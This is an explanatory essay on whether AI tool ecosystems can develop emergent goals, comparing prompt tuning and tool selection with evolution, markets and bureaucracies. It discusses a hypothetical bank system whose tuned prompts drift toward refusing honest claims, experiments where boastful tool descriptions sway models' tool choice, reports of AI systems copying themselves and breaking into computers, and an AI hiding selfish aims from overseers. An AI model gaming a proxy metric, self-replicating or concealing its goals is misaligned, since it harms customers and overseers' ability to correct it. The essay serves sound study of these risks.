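# How speed, exact copying and reasoning components limit comparisons of AI systems with evolution, markets and bureaucracies

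## What is being compared, and what would make the comparison sound?

An AI tool ecosystem is a collection of AI models, agents, prompts and software tools that call one another, and whose operators keep, change or drop parts according to results. An agent is a language model with instructions and access to tools, so it can look things up and take actions as well as write text. Some researchers worry that such a collection could come to behave as if it had a goal of its own, a goal that nobody designed and that no single part needs to have. This is usually called emergent agency. Part of the case for taking it seriously is that biological evolution, markets and bureaucracies have all produced goal-directed behaviour in wholes whose parts were doing something else.

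AI tool ecosystems differ somewhat from evolution, markets and bureaucracies. A round of trying variants and keeping the best can take hours, operators can copy a part exactly, and the parts can reason. These differences might make agency emerge faster and be stronger. They might also make a system easier to audit and redesign, and a single difference could have both effects.

### One change in a customer-service system

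Suppose a hypothetical bank uses AI to answer its customers' messages, with a system whose parts resemble ones that companies and researchers have described. A router first picks which agent should handle a message. The router in *TCAndon-Router* (2026) is a language model. It receives its instructions, the customer's query and a plain-language description of every available agent in one long prompt, and returns its reasoning and the agents it has picked. A simpler router, from *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), labels retail and airline sessions as simple or complex, and runs on the same language model as the service agent.

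The router passes requests to specialised agents. *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a tiny pilot at a UK utility company, with three testers and 24 emails. Its agents extracted the details from an incoming email, gathered the relevant help articles and customer records, and drafted a reply. Specialised agents in turn use a tool registry, a catalogue of the software they may call. These catalogues can be large. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) covers a deployed workplace assistant with 110 agents and 584 tools, many of which overlap in what they do.

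The bank also has an automatic prompt tuner called GEPA, software that rewrites the agents' instructions. Suppose the bank uses it on the agent for disputed card payments, which does badly on the bank's chosen measure, the share of disputes closed within a day. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes the steps. GEPA keeps a pool of prompt versions and picks one from among those that score best on at least some test cases. It runs the system on a small batch of practice cases. A language model then reads the full transcripts, with the feedback on each case, and writes a revised prompt. Say the revision adds a line telling the agent to ask the customer for the transaction number and close the case if none arrives by evening. GEPA tries the new version on the small batch and, if the score goes up, on the full validation set. The version then joins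 the pool with a record of the versions it came from, as *GEPA* (2025) specifies. When the allotted trials run out, the bank gets the version with the best overall score.

A selection cycle is one such round of producing variants, scoring them and keeping the best, and the selection criterion is the measure that decides which ones stay. The bank's criterion counts closed disputes, whether or not the customer got any money back. Customers who have lost their receipts now tend to give up. If the bank tunes its router on the same criterion, the router will send this agent more of the awkward cases, because they close quickly there. *EvolveRouter* (2026) describes a framework that tunes routing and agent prompts together, so both changes could come from a single run. After a few cycles the system turns away poorly documented claims, although nobody at the bank asked for that and no component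 is instructed to keep payouts down.

A rising score can hide losses in real selection cycles too. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four tuning methods, including GEPA, on two "harnesses" (the software that surrounds a model and turns its outputs into actions), with 97 banking tasks and 89 coding tasks. The model's weights stayed fixed. All sixteen winning agents solved some tasks that the original had never solved in eight attempts, and lost some that the original had solved at least once. In one banking run, the average success rate rose from 27.4 to 32.6 percent while the agent lost ten tasks. Some of these changes are probably luck, since eight attempts are not many. But Wang and colleagues read the transcripts for 22 of the larger changes and found a rough pattern, in which the winners had mostly improved at keeping track of files and the order of actions,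 and had more often got worse than better at matching dates and product conditions to the evidence.

Companies already change live AI systems based on results, though people are still involved in the process. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 support staff judged AI-drafted replies as part of their ordinary work, over more than 5,000 cases. Airbnb used their judgments to retrain the models that retrieve, rank and write, and the time for an update fell from three months to weeks. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA engineers replaced the router model in a staff assistant with one about a tenth of its size, which reached 96 percent accuracy and cut the delay by 70 percent.

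### Agency, and a test for it

Whether the bank's system as a whole has the goal of keeping payouts down depends on what it means to have a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

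*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines the idea formally. A context *c* is the way everything else in the situation works, and *s*(*c*) is the rule of behaviour the system adopts in that context. The system is an agent with respect to a utility function *U* if, in every context *c*, no available rule gives a higher expected value of *U* than *s*(*c*). If *U* is constant, every rule is equally good and even the rock counts as an agent, so the paper adds that a non-trivial agent must behave differently in at least two contexts.

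In plainer terms, the test is whether a system reaches the same outcome by new means when conditions change. Thermostats show why the words "new means" matter. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, count a house with a thermostat as goal-directed, because its temperature returns to the set point after a disturbance. Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat, because if someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on switching it on in the cold. Both are right about the thermostat. It copes with an open window and fails when its one method stops working. (Its designers, had they known about the rewiring, would have built it differently, so Kenton and colleagues do treat the thermostat and its design process together as an agent.)

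That last point also applies to the bank. An agent with a fixed prompt can adjust within a conversation, but its instructions stay the same. The tuner rewrites those instructions when they stop working, so a test of the whole system has to leave the tuner running. Suppose a regulator forbids the bank to close a dispute over a missing transaction number, and payouts rise. The bank then runs several selection cycles without any manager stepping in. If payouts drift back down by some other route, such as a longer form or sending claims to a slower queue, the system has passed the test for that outcome. If payouts stay up, the old prompt was only a habit.

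The result is also a matter of degree. Lee and McShea measure persistence, which is how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards the goal after it is knocked off course. They also measure plasticity, which is how much a more distant starting point lengthens the system's path compared with a perfectly direct one. They applied both measures to bacteria swimming towards a chemical that attracts them and to a person following a source of heat. One could do the same for payouts at a bank, given enough disturbances to average over.

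None of this requires the system to choose its own goals. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) use "functional agency" for a system that acts towards an objective, represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. Such a system can choose how to pursue its objective, which may come from elsewhere. They argue that a collection of fairly simple agents can have more functional agency than any of its members.

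Agency is emergent when it belongs to the whole system and nobody designed it in. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes between capabilities and goals. A termite colony builds mounds well, though no single termite can build one. Treating a mound as the colony's goal also predicts what the colony does, whereas attributing that goal to a single termite would explain little. Actor-critic learning, a standard machine learning method, is a cleaner example. One component, the actor, picks whichever action a second component, the critic, rates highest. The critic optimises only the accuracy of its ratings. Neither component maximises the real reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, the pair behaves exactly like a single agent that does.

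They also prove that if the rules governing the parts of a would-be agent stay the same whatever happens elsewhere, the whole cannot be a non-trivial agent, given a technical condition on how the simplified description maps onto the detailed one. A tuner that rewrites prompts in response to results removes this obstacle, because it changes the rules that govern the parts.

All this shows that emergent agency is possible in principle, but there is much less evidence of it in deployed AI. The closest AI example in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is hypothetical. In it, a group of moderation bots shifts a population's political views, although each bot only promotes engagement or filters unwanted posts. As of February 2025, the paper could point to simple robots that build structures together without central control, but to no case of collective agency among agents built on large language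 models.

Some philosophers doubt that any such test measures a real property. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that a score for goal-directedness only reports how well a formal model fits a system. In its running example, a mouse in a maze that heads for the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The bank's behaviour so far also fits several goals, including low payouts, fast closure and a high score. Further disturbances can distinguish some of these. If the bank changes the measure so that only disputes settled in the customer's favour count, a system that had been following the score will start paying out. The objection is correct to the extent that there will always be finer distinctions that no one has tested. But a comparison can be sound without settling what any system really wants, if it uses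 a named outcome, a stated set of disturbances and the same question for each system.

### The argument from precedent

The argument that leads from older systems to AI has two premises and a cautious conclusion:

1. In evolution, markets and bureaucracies, selection and incentives have produced wholes that pursue goals their parts do not pursue.
2. AI tool ecosystems contain selection and incentives.
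3. Therefore AI tool ecosystems may also come to pursue goals that their parts do not pursue.

Versions of the comparison draw on different precedents. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) likens advanced AI agents to living things and appeals to the biologist Richard Lewontin's general conditions for natural selection. Whether those conditions fit AI tools is a separate question. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) starts from institutions, treating corporations as something like computers and the AI agents inside them as replicating units that survive by predicting accurately and making money.

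In evolution, termite colonies left more descendants when their members responded to one another in ways that kept the mound standing, and no termite had to know this. In a market, a metal shortage raises the metal's price, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to a substitute, and mining companies reopen old pits. Supply and demand return to balance by whatever means are cheapest at the time, although each firm is pursuing its own profit.

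A stylised example for bureaucracies is a benefits office that promotes managers whose teams close the most files. When a court strikes down the usual ground for rejecting claims, the office soon closes as many files as before by rejecting claims for missing paperwork. The first premise is hardest to establish for bureaucracies, because managers can see what earns promotion and some people in the office may share the goal that an outside observer would ascribe to the whole office. If they do, that goal is less emergent than it seems.

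Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, that each voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. When the median vote decided, this model cut the prediction error by 88.6 percent compared with assuming that nothing had changed. Under a more elaborate scheme from auction theory, it cut the error by 95 percent. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, it did 9.3 percent worse than assuming no change. The simulation is deliberately simple and concerns voting rather than selection. But the citizens acted on their preferences in all three versions, and only some ways of combining their choices produced a country that behaved like an agent. So the second premise is too weak as it stands,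 because it also matters how selection and incentives connect the parts to the whole.

### What a good analogy requires

The philosopher Paul Bartha summarises his standard for analogical arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Such an argument compares a source we know about with a target we want to learn about. We conclude from the features they share that the target probably or possibly has some further feature of the source.

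Counting similarities or differences is a poor way to judge an argument by analogy. Being the same colour, for swans, follows the same logical rules as being congruent, for line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour flock together is no reason to expect congruent line segments to gather in groups. A box differs from a rectangle in many ways, yet the fact that a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with a given perimeter is a decent reason to guess that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with a given surface area.

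Bartha instead requires two things. There must be a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further feature (he calls this prior association), and there must be no critical difference that would stop it from holding in the target. Physicists once reasoned successfully about heat as if it were a fluid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the analogy became unacceptable by the philosopher Mary Hesse's standard once physicists found that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. Bartha himself thinks that whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw.

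The philosopher of science John Norton goes further and holds that no general scheme can certify an analogy. In his view, which Bartha (2020) discusses in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, whether an analogy is sound depends on local facts about the things compared. Here the two philosophers give much the same advice, which is to find out what produced the outcome in the source and then look for it in the target.

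In evolution, markets and bureaucracies, selection produces goal-directed wholes in roughly this way. The parts vary, and something keeps some variants and drops others depending on a result that the parts produce together. When conditions change and the old way of getting that result fails, variants that restore it spread. After enough rounds, the whole returns to that result after many kinds of disruption. This process is the prior association, and a difference between AI and the older systems is relevant if it changes how variants arise, what decides which of them stay, how they spread, or how soon the next round begins. The fact that AI runs on silicon is not relevant in itself, but speed, exact copying and reasoning all appear to be.

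The evidence a comparison needs also depends on the conclusion drawn from it. A causal path shared by the systems being compared is enough to justify investigating whether AI tool ecosystems may develop goals of their own. Claiming that they will do so faster than markets did requires evidence about AI systems themselves, because that is a claim about rates.

The table sets the four systems side by side. The durations are rough.

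| System | What selection keeps or drops | Length of a selection cycle | Copying of parts | Can the parts reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Genes, through the organisms that carry them | One generation: under an hour for some bacteria, decades for large mammals | Very accurate for genes, with occasional mutations; sex reshuffles them | Genes and cells cannot |
| Markets | Products, firms and ways of working | Weeks for some products, years for most firms | Rivals can imitate a product, but less easily the skills behind it | Yes, they are people |
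| Bureaucracies | Rules, procedures and appointments | Often a budget year or a round of promotions | Exact for written rules, inexact for the staff who apply them | Yes, they are people |
| AI tool ecosystems | Models, prompts, tools and routes between them | Hours at the fast end; weeks in the Airbnb pilot of Zhao and colleagues | Exact for weights, code and instructions | Yes, though unevenly |

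None of the three properties (speed, exact copying and reasoning) sets AI apart from all three precedents on its own. Some bacteria go through a generation faster than many prompt tuners complete a cycle, a ministry can send an identical form to every office in the country, and traders and civil servants reason as part of their work. The combination of all three properties in the same component has no precedent. A ministry can copy a form exactly, but the form does not reason about the cases it governs, and the ministry cannot make a thousand copies of a capable civil servant overnight.

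Reasoning is the difference people most often get wrong, because they raise it with evolution in mind. Mutations arise without regard to the problems they may solve, whereas GEPA's revisions come from a model that has read the transcripts and has some idea of what went wrong. This is a large difference from evolution, and it is on the causal path because it changes how variants arise. But GEPA shares this feature with a benefits office, where the manager who thinks of the missing-paperwork rule has also looked at the files and worked out what would close them. Like that manager, a component that can reason may infer what the selection criterion rewards and act on it before any selection has taken place. Unlike a gene, it may also recognize that the criterion is a bad one and report this.

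Offices and firms are therefore better precedents than termites for how parts that reason affect a goal-directed whole. But they are imperfect precedents, because the people in an office differ from one another and have loyalties outside it, so one clerk may find another's scheme foolish or wrong. In the retail and airline system from *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, the router and the service agent are the same model with different instructions, which makes them more alike than two clerks would be.

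## Is change among AI tools really a selection process?

The argument from precedent was based on the assumption that AI tool ecosystems contain selection. Operators certainly keep some tools and drop others, but this is not enough to show that the tools evolve by selection. People also keep some shirts and throw others away, and their wardrobes do not evolve as a result.

Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in 1970. Individuals in a population must differ (variation), those differences must cause them to survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in success), and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that made the parents successful (inheritance). Shirts don't meet these conditions because they have no offspring. The conditions do not mention DNA or living things, and the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that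 Darwin already applied natural selection to languages.

### Prompts, models, agent designs and tools

The prompts in a tuner like the bank's meet all three conditions for selection. Rewriting makes them vary, each new version keeps most of its parent's text, and versions that score well have more descendants.

Models and agent designs meet the conditions for selection more loosely. Developers customise earlier models, and even when they train a new one from scratch, they reuse architectures and datasets that worked. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* counts this as inheritance. Engineers also copy and alter working agent designs, and some research systems now do this automatically. A model or design succeeds when more people run it or build on it.

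Tools in a registry are the doubtful case of selection. They vary, and agents call some of them far more than others, but frequent use does not by itself produce new tools that inherit a popular tool's features. If the registry's owner only deletes tools that nobody uses, the registry can lose its worst tools but cannot build up improvements over many rounds. It starts to evolve when developers copy the code or the description of a popular tool into their next one.

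One can also ask how much of a change is due to selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* relies on the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of some trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is an individual's trait, *w* is its number of offspring, *w̄* is the average number of offspring, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an individual's offspring and the individual itself. The first term is selection, which is large when individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The second term covers any change in the trait from parent to offspring.

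Suppose the bank's tuner holds four prompts for disputed payments, and only one contains the line with the evening deadline. In the next round, that prompt has three descendants, one of the others has one, and the remaining two have none. The share of prompts with the line rises from a quarter to three quarters, entirely through selection. Now suppose the language model also adds the line while rewriting the one descendant that lacks it. The share then rises from a quarter to 100 percent, with two thirds of the increase due to selection and one third to rewriting.

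In biology, the second term is usually small for a single generation because mutations are rare and undirected. It can be large in a prompt tuner, where a model rewrites prompts to improve their scores. Change among AI tools is therefore partly selection and partly something more like editing, in proportions that vary by case.

### More and less Darwinian populations

Lewontin's list gives minimum conditions, and short lists like it have known problem cases. Godfrey-Smith discusses some involving age structure and heredity in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he replaced the yes-or-no question with one of degree. Populations differ in how faithfully they copy, how much they vary, whether small changes have small effects, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Those that do well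 on most counts are paradigm cases, which can produce complex organs such as eyes, and others are marginal. As marginal cases, Boudry and Friederich cite empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which reproduce without varying.

By this standard, prompts in a tuner are fairly Darwinian and most tool registries are marginal cases. Competition matters too. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that competition over reproduction is a core attribute of paradigm Darwinian populations. Two tools that look up exchange rates compete for each call, but neither competes with a calendar tool. A large registry is therefore best seen as many small populations, one for each job that several tools can do.

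Boudry and Friederich think that AI in general is some way from the paradigm case of natural selection, partly because developers borrow freely from one another, which tangles lines of descent so that natural selection "loses traction". This reason seems weak, because borrowing can speed up adaptation even though it makes ancestry harder to trace. Bacteria also pick up genes from unrelated bacteria, and this has helped them evolve resistance to antibiotics. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* makes this comparison, and adds that a language model might identify a function it lacks and then find the code for it.

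Boudry and Friederich's other, stronger reason is that engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and people decide which systems to keep. They consider how far intelligent agents direct the process to be the most important dimension, and it is the basis of their disagreement with Dan Hendrycks, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

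### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks argues that competition leads companies and armies to adopt whichever AI agents perform best. He expects them to check the agents' work closely at first, but less after months without a serious mistake, because checking is expensive. Different users also give their agents different constraints. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so now and then the second agent does better. He concludes that as users copy the agents that do better, the traits that help an agent to spread build up over many generations, whatever its first developers had in mind.

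Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. Selfishness in this sense requires no bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out. Altruism does evolve among relatives and among animals that can return favours, but Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect humans from AIs that had surpassed them. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. If he is right, it is not enough for some developers to build safe agents, because selfish ones will outcompete them.

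Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in success. They deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs meet these conditions as much as wolves do, but in many breeds people killed the aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which made those breeds meek. They argue that Hendrycks starts with a broad sense of "natural selection" that includes dog breeding, but reaches his conclusion using a narrower sense in which selection is blind.

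Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI meets that test, since GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Domestication does not guarantee safety, and they mention fighting dogs and military AI as cases where the breeder wants aggression. They also consider the objection that a clever AI might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them. They reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the objection cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to an argument about natural selection, but it is less reassuring to anyone who thinks training could produce selfishness in some other way, a possibility they say they are not addressing.

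The reply is logically sound, since selection produces selfishness only if selfish variants are the ones that get copied. But the dog breeder in the analogy is a person who can see the dog, knows what a good dog is like and will not breed from one that bites. In an AI tool ecosystem, the selector is often not such a person.

### Selection by score

Boudry argues that even when an automatic metric selects among AI systems, people chose the metric. His 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves. He notes that coding benchmarks set by people largely determine which agents have descendants, and he counts this as domestication.

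However, people can choose a metric and still dislike what it produces. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model this mathematically. In their model, the members of a lineage each take one of two actions. In any generation only one action works, and it is the same one for everybody. If the first action works with probability *p*, the lineage does best in the long run when a share *p* of its members take it, since a lineage that bets everything on one action will sooner or later be wiped out. If the share is *f* instead, the lineage loses this much expected growth (measured in logarithms) in each generation:

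*R* = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

The loss is zero when *f* equals *p*. Suppose the members now learn, produce variants of themselves and keep the variants that an evaluator scores highest, but the evaluator is wrong about *p*. If the first action works 70 percent of the time and the evaluator scores variants as if it worked 90 percent of the time, the lineage moves towards 90 percent. Its score keeps improving, but once it reaches 90 percent it grows about 14 percent more slowly per generation than it could. Lo and Zhao prove that trying more variants only brings the lineage to the wrong target sooner. Natural selection on actual results can eventually correct the population, but this may be slow.

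For the bank, the actual results are account closures and letters from regulators, which arrive well after the tuner has finished. The model leaves out the possibility that somebody notices and changes the metric, which is the most important thing a real breeder does.

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has a goal in mind, from unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without any plan for the breed. The bank's tuner selects methodically for fast closure and unconsciously for anything that goes with it, including the refusal of poorly documented claims.

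The evening-deadline line is selfish in Hendrycks's technical sense, because it spreads through the pool of prompts at the customers' expense. Boudry and Friederich would probably call this description empty. They write that one could equally say the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people by making puppies cute, but that this adds nothing, since we already know that people like cute puppies. The cases differ somewhat, because the owners wanted floppy ears, while nobody at the bank wanted to refuse honest claims. The score therefore explains why the line spread, and the bank's wishes do not, but the explanation still doesn't depend on what the line is "trying" to do. The domestication reply is right that selfishness is the wrong thing to look for here, but that does not mean the breeder gets what he wants.

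In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control. They argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

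In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that this was true of all breeding until recently, since dog breeders knew nothing about genes. The history of breeding partly supports each side. Breeders got docile dogs by looking only at behaviour, but they also got potatoes that were unexpectedly poisonous, as Boudry and Friederich themselves mention. The bank's problem is similar to the one with the potatoes. Wang and colleagues' tuning experiments suggest that such problems may be common, since every winning agent could no longer solve some tasks that the original could.

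### Selection by customers

In a market, many people make choices and no one controls the result. Boudry and Friederich agree that this can lead to outcomes no one intended, but they deny that it must make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to some early critics' predictions. They attribute these improvements to customers' concern for safety, backed by regulations and liability laws.

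Economists have long treated competition among firms as a kind of selection. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Eventually only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might take them for good planners. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes, although no traveller has changed course. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive whether they planned well or were lucky. Alchian's example illustrates how a whole can adapt while its parts do nothing new, which is close to what emergent agency requires.

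The example of the travellers lacks inheritance, which Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter added in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that a firm's routines, meaning its regular ways of doing things such as setting prices, hiring staff and ordering stock, play the part that genes play in biology. A firm with profitable routines expands, so its routines govern more of the industry. When profits fall, firms search for new routines and keep the ones they find. That makes the theory Lamarckian, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

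AI tools fit this theory better than they fit Darwin's. A prompt is a routine written out in full, and a tuner, like a firm, looks for something better when results are poor. A firm's routine is much harder to copy exactly than a prompt, even between the firm's own branches. Industries are therefore the first place to look for a precedent for selection among AI tools, because selection and deliberate search have long operated together there.

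How well a market protects people depends on what customers can see. Plane crashes make the news, but a bank's customers cannot easily find out how many honest claims it rejects, and a company that buys a customer-service agent may see only its price and how quickly it closes cases. *Evolvable AI* raises a version of this worry in a passage that Boudry quotes: even if AI companies select for docility, downstream platforms may select for engagement or for getting past filters.

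Boudry compares this to medieval farming, where thousands of breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dogs and crops. He suggests that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one bad type. He adds that when somebody breeds an AI for addictiveness, the harm comes from human greed, as it does with cigarettes, rather than from blind evolution. Both points are reasonable, but the first depends on buyers differing in which defects they can see. Buyers who want different things may still all miss the same defect, and then their choices do nothing to remove it. Greed explains why a firm wants fast closures, but not why it has a refusal policy that it never considered.

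### Selection by language models

Language models also select among tools whenever an agent picks one. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how they choose. The researchers took 258 test cases from a public benchmark, each with a user's request and one tool that could fulfil it. They added a second tool that did exactly the same thing and edited only its description. Because models tend to prefer whichever tool comes first, the researchers ran every case in both orders, for a total of 516 cases, and counted how often the model used each tool correctly.

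One added sentence made a large difference. It claimed that the tool was the most effective one for the purpose and that models should call it whenever possible. With that sentence, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 78.3 percent of cases and the original in 10.5 percent. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was swayed about as much. Some of the other edits also worked, though not equally well on both models:

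| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1: edited tool against original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited tool against original |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is the most effective and that models should call it whenever possible | 78.3% against 10.5% | 66.9% against 8.5% |
| Says it is actively maintained | 79.7% against 18.6% | 47.7% against 27.1% |
| Says over 100,000 users trust it | 57.9% against 45.0% | 38.2% against 37.8% |
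| Rewritten in a professional tone | 50.6% against 45.7% | 37.4% against 38.0% |
| Several edits combined | 75.6% against 6.2% | 69.6% against 6.2% |

Faghih and colleagues then ran a larger test on ten models with 1,316 cases. On average, the models used the tool with the boastful sentence in 81.8 percent of cases and the plain one in 7.3 percent. Reasoning ability evidently did not protect against this effect, since o4-mini, a model built for reasoning, was the most easily swayed. It used the boastful tool in 87.2 percent of cases and the plain one in almost none.

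The order in which tools are listed is just as relevant to selection. When both tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent. One criterion in Godfrey-Smith's scheme is whether an individual's success depends on its own features, and here a tool's success depended mostly on its place in the list.

The two tools in this experiment did the same job, so choosing the one with the boastful description did no harm, and GPT-4.1 completed about 80 percent of the requests either way. The experiment shows that presentation decides which of two equally good tools a model chooses, but not that a bad tool with a good description would beat a good tool. Most of the ten models were also small, and all of them are now old.

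More recent evidence suggests that models are not good at selecting against bad tools either. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models access to web search, a helper model and a program that runs code, then corrupted what these tools returned. On average, the models adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68 percent of the time for web search. Often they had answered correctly without a tool. Some adopted the wrong result even after questioning it in their reasoning or writing down the correct answer. An agent that accepts bad results has little reason to stop calling the tool that produces them.

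Neither experiment ran for more than one generation. Presentation can win out over time only if someone or something keeps the successful wording in later versions. Developers who can see how often agents call their tools have an obvious motive to do this, and an automatic tuner that scored wording by the number of calls would do it too. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* had already listed "appearing useful" alongside being useful among the traits likely to spread, which now looks like a good guess for tool descriptions. Faghih and colleagues suggest giving models a record of how each tool has actually performed, which would at least tie a tool's success to how well it works.

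Selection of this kind would not make the whole system more like an agent, however. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems do not face pressure to survive. This is largely true of a tool registry, which favours tools that advertise well and attract calls, whatever they do to the customer's request. In the bank's tuner, by contrast, a prompt succeeds when the whole system closes more disputes. Selecting parts by a result they produce together could give the whole system a goal, even without pressure on whole systems to survive.

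### Breeding without a breeder

Everyone in this debate agrees that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral. They disagree with Müller and colleagues about how close this is. Boudry holds that AI has been under total domestication throughout its history. Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other computers to do so. They say this is not yet evolution, but it makes evolution outside human control possible.

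Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn the distinction between breeder and ecosystem into questions about a particular system. Can it create new instances of itself? Do its prompts, memories or tools persist and pass to later versions? Does something make them vary? Does some reward or benchmark select among them? Can the system act on the world, for example through a browser or an institution's procedures?

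The bank's system meets all of these conditions except the first. It cannot set up new copies of itself, because the bank decides how many agents run and when the tuner stops. This keeps the system from going feral, but it would not have stopped the drift towards refusing claims, which needed only the other four conditions.

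## How fast are selection cycles, and what sets their pace?

The bank's prompts drifted towards refusing claims within a few selection cycles. Whether this takes an afternoon or several years depends on how long a cycle lasts. Every cycle has three stages, in which people or software produce variants, evaluate them and deploy the winners. If each stage has to finish before the next one starts, then

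rate of change = change per cycle / (*P* + *E* + *D*)

where *P*, *E* and *D* are the times for producing, evaluating and deploying. In other words, the rate is the change per cycle multiplied by the number of cycles that fit into a month or a year.

When one stage is much longer than the others, it sets the pace almost alone. Suppose a language model needs five minutes to write a new prompt for the bank, and switching the live system over takes an hour. The bank cares about whether its customers stay, which takes three months to find out, so only four cycles fit into a year. A model that writes prompts ten times faster would save four and a half minutes per cycle, which makes no practical difference. The bank could try a hundred prompts at once on separate groups of customers, and the best of a hundred will probably be better than the best of two. This increases the change per cycle, but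 the bank still has to wait three months before it can build on the winner.

The wait at each step matters because good designs often take many successive steps. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by selection. The system needed 15 successive changes to turn a standard program into one that finds faster ways of multiplying matrices. Fifteen changes take almost four years at three months each, but less than four hours at 15 minutes each.

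### Why developers use fast proxies

A bank that does not want to wait three months to measure retention will look for a proxy, a quick measure used in place of the slow one. Examples are the share of disputes closed within a day and the rating a customer gives at the end of a chat. With a daily measure, the bank can complete about 90 cycles in the time that one cycle based on retention takes.

A bad proxy can still look like the better choice. Suppose each cycle guided by the proxy improves retention only a twentieth as much as a cycle guided by retention itself. After three months, the 90 quick cycles have produced four and a half times the improvement of the one slow cycle. But a proxy that helps at first can later do harm. Early revisions may close disputes faster by removing pointless delays, which customers like. Once the easy delays are gone, the evening-deadline line may be the best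 remaining way to raise the score. If so, the bank then loses customers at the speed of the fast cycle, and the retention figures that would reveal this are up to three months behind. Whether anyone steps in sooner depends on how quickly people can notice the problem and act.

Some proxies work well. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. Testing every candidate rule on live machines would have been slow and risky, so the engineers scored them in a simulator that replayed past workloads. They tested the best rule on recent workloads not used in the search, then rolled it out to all of Google's data centres and measured its effect there. The new rule recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity on average, in line with the simulator's results. Customers are harder to simulate than machines, and a bank that didn't measure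 results after rollout would not know how good its proxy was.

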